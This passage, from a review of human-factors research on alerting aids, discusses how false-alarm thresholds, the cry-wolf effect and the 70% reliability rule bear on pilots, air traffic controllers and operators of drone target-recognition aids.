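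The better tracking is also hard to explain. Colcombe's eye-movement recordings showed no effect of the threshold on where pilots looked, although pilots with fewer misses to worry about should have looked less at the traffic display. She suggests that the low threshold left them with more mental capacity in general. However, when the threshold was low, pilots using the simple two-state alert took 1.3 seconds longer to notice conflicts the aid had missed, which points to greater reliance on the aid.

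#### The contradiction in Colcombe's dissertation

Colcombe's results chapters don't support the claim in her abstract that more false alarms harmed tracking and memory. Her first two experiments are the ones in the journal article, with the same tracking scores, and in her final chapter she favours the lower threshold. Only the third and fourth experiments included memory tasks, and both used the low threshold throughout, so they couldn't show how changing it affects memory.

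#### Why the result may not carry over to rare targets

Because about half of the aircraft in these experiments were on a conflict course, lowering the threshold reduced the share of true alerts only from 78% to about 70%. Given Schuler's slope, this drop would lower blind compliance by about six percentage points, so the experiments barely tested the cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe advise caution about much lower thresholds and very rare events, where well under half of alerts may be true.

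If only 1% of aircraft had been on a conflict course and the aid had kept its hit and false-alarm rates, about 2% of its alerts would have been true at the lower threshold and about 3% at the balanced one. An aid with a $d'$ of about 1.5 is too weak for such rare events at either threshold, so engineers would do better to improve the detector first.

#### Using two thresholds

An aid can also indicate how certain each alert is. Wickens and Colcombe tested a version that used "conflict" for clear cases and "traffic" for borderline ones. In theory, pilots could respond to the clear warnings at once and finish what they were doing before turning to the others.

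With two-level alerts, pilots responded more slowly to borderline warnings, but their tracking was no better than with the simple alert. In the first experiment, it was worse (a tracking error of 282 against 265). Colcombe thinks the decision may have been too simple for the extra information to help, and that such alerts could be more useful when operators can't inspect the raw data. In a search task by St. John and Manes, information about the aid's certainty improved accuracy, but participants had no other task to do at the same time. Searching for targets from a drone combines a difficult judgement with other work, so neither result shows whether two-level alerts would help there.

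### False alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers work with frequent false alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts in en route control, which handles aircraft between airports, and 44% in terminal control, which handles aircraft near airports. For en route warnings that an aircraft was too low, the figure was 91%.

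Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for a cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers, because investigators had partly blamed the effect for some aircraft collisions. They analysed flight tracks and controllers' behaviour around 495 en route conflict alerts. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with a range of 28% to 58% across control centres. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but there was no evidence that controllers ignored true alerts or responded to them late. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers five facilities and gives nearly the same figures, so it isn't separate evidence.

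This evidence is valuable because it comes from trained people doing their real job. It shows that an aid can give many false alerts without a cry-wolf effect, but the conditions were favourable, since 42% of alerts were true even at the worst centre. That is about the same share as with the high threshold in the invented example. The low threshold in that example, with only 9% true cues, is a much harder case.

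Controllers also watch the traffic continuously, so they often notice a conflict before the aid alerts them. They therefore learn little from true alerts and can easily dismiss false ones. A drone operator, by contrast, usually learns of a camouflaged vehicle from the cue. Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was harder to visualise, controllers relied on the alerting system more and complied with its alerts less. Target search is probably closer to those harder cases.

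The comparison also covered only five centres, so differences in traffic or working practices could hide a moderate effect of false alerts. The nuisance-alert estimates can't resolve this, because they were based partly on how often controllers responded, and a true alert that a controller ignored could have counted as a nuisance.

### The 70% rule

Designers sometimes use a simpler guide, which is that an aid should be at least about 70% reliable. This figure comes from Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis, *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*. In *Separation Management* (2012), Rein, Masalonis and colleagues describe how Wickens and Dixon arrived at it and repeat the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

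Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of people's performance with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison 1 if performance was significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference, though a few received 2 or −2. They fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

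The limit comes from how people use aids. Even a weak detector provides some information, so an operator who gave its advice exactly the right weight would never do worse with it than without it. Aids do harm when people rely on them too much or are slowed down by them.

Scoring by significance also loses information, because a large effect in a small study can score 0 and a trivial effect in a large study can score 1. Rein and colleagues instead measured each effect in standard deviations, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies, some of them new. Their line crossed zero at 65% reliability, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped.

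The crossing point also depends on very few experiments. All the negative effects came from two studies by one research group: the drone experiments by Dixon and Wickens and the laboratory tracking experiment. Without them, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a crossing point.

Aids with similar reliability had very different effects. In the tracking experiment, the 60% reliable false-alarm-prone aid lowered performance by more than two standard deviations on both measures in the analysis. The miss-prone aid, also 60% reliable, lowered it by one standard deviation on one measure and raised it by 0.4 on the other. In a visual search experiment by Galster and colleagues, a 67% reliable aid raised performance by about three standard deviations. The target-search aid in the drone simulator also helped, with a reported reliability of 60%.

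This variation is probably due in part to differences in how well people perform without help. Most of the studies tested non-experts, and only one was about air traffic control. Rein and colleagues warn that experienced controllers already perform so well that even an aid that is 80% or 90% reliable might harm their work.

#### One aid, two reliabilities

A reliability figure also depends on what researchers count as a correct judgement. The full formula counts correct rejections, while a stricter one leaves them out:

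$$R_{\text{all}} = \frac{\text{hits} + \text{correct rejections}}{\text{all events}} \qquad R_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

Rein and colleagues applied both formulas to a conflict probe, software that warns controllers of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Engineers had tested it on about 17,000 pairs of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. With its best settings, the probe was 96.4% reliable by the full formula and 19.2% by the strict one, so whether it was above the 70% line depended on the formula.

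Neither formula is obviously right. Many of the pairs were so far apart that no controller would have worried about them, so the full formula credits the probe for very easy decisions. The strict formula gives it no credit even for correctly not alerting to a close but safe pass. The studies behind the 70% figure differed in whether and how they counted correct rejections, so that figure mixes the two measures.

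In the invented example, the aid with the low threshold is 90% reliable by the full formula and 9% by the strict one. With the high threshold, it is 99% reliable by the full formula and 35% by the strict one. But an aid that never gave a cue would also be 99% reliable by the full formula, because 990 of the 1,000 frames are empty. When targets are rare, a designer who aims for the highest overall reliability can end up with an aid that finds no targets.

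The share of alerts that are true is closer to what operators experience. For the conflict probe, that share was about 20% at best, even though the probe caught about 91% of conflicts and gave false alarms for as few as 3.5% of harmless pairs. Rein and colleagues consider this share the easiest measure to explain to controllers, but they found no reliable relationship between it and how much an aid helped. This finding is weak evidence that the share is unimportant, because the studies covered such different tasks and few took place under realistic conditions.

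### What a test of a military aid needs to measure

A single accuracy figure is little help in setting the alert threshold of a military target-recognition aid. A useful test report includes the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections at several thresholds, along with the definition of an empty scene. It also includes the number of false alarms per hour, since that determines how often the aid interrupts the operator.

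The share of scenes with targets matters as much as the error rates. Suppose engineers test the aid from the invented example on 1,000 frames, half of which contain a target. At the low threshold, it gives 475 true cues and 50 false ones, so 90% of its cues are true. Operators would have good reason to act on nearly every cue, and the low threshold would perform better than the high one. But if 10 of the 1,000 frames contained a target, only 9% of the cues would be true. To find out whether the low threshold would still perform better in the field, engineers have to make targets as rare in the test as they are in the field, and run the test long enough for operators to come to expect false alarms.
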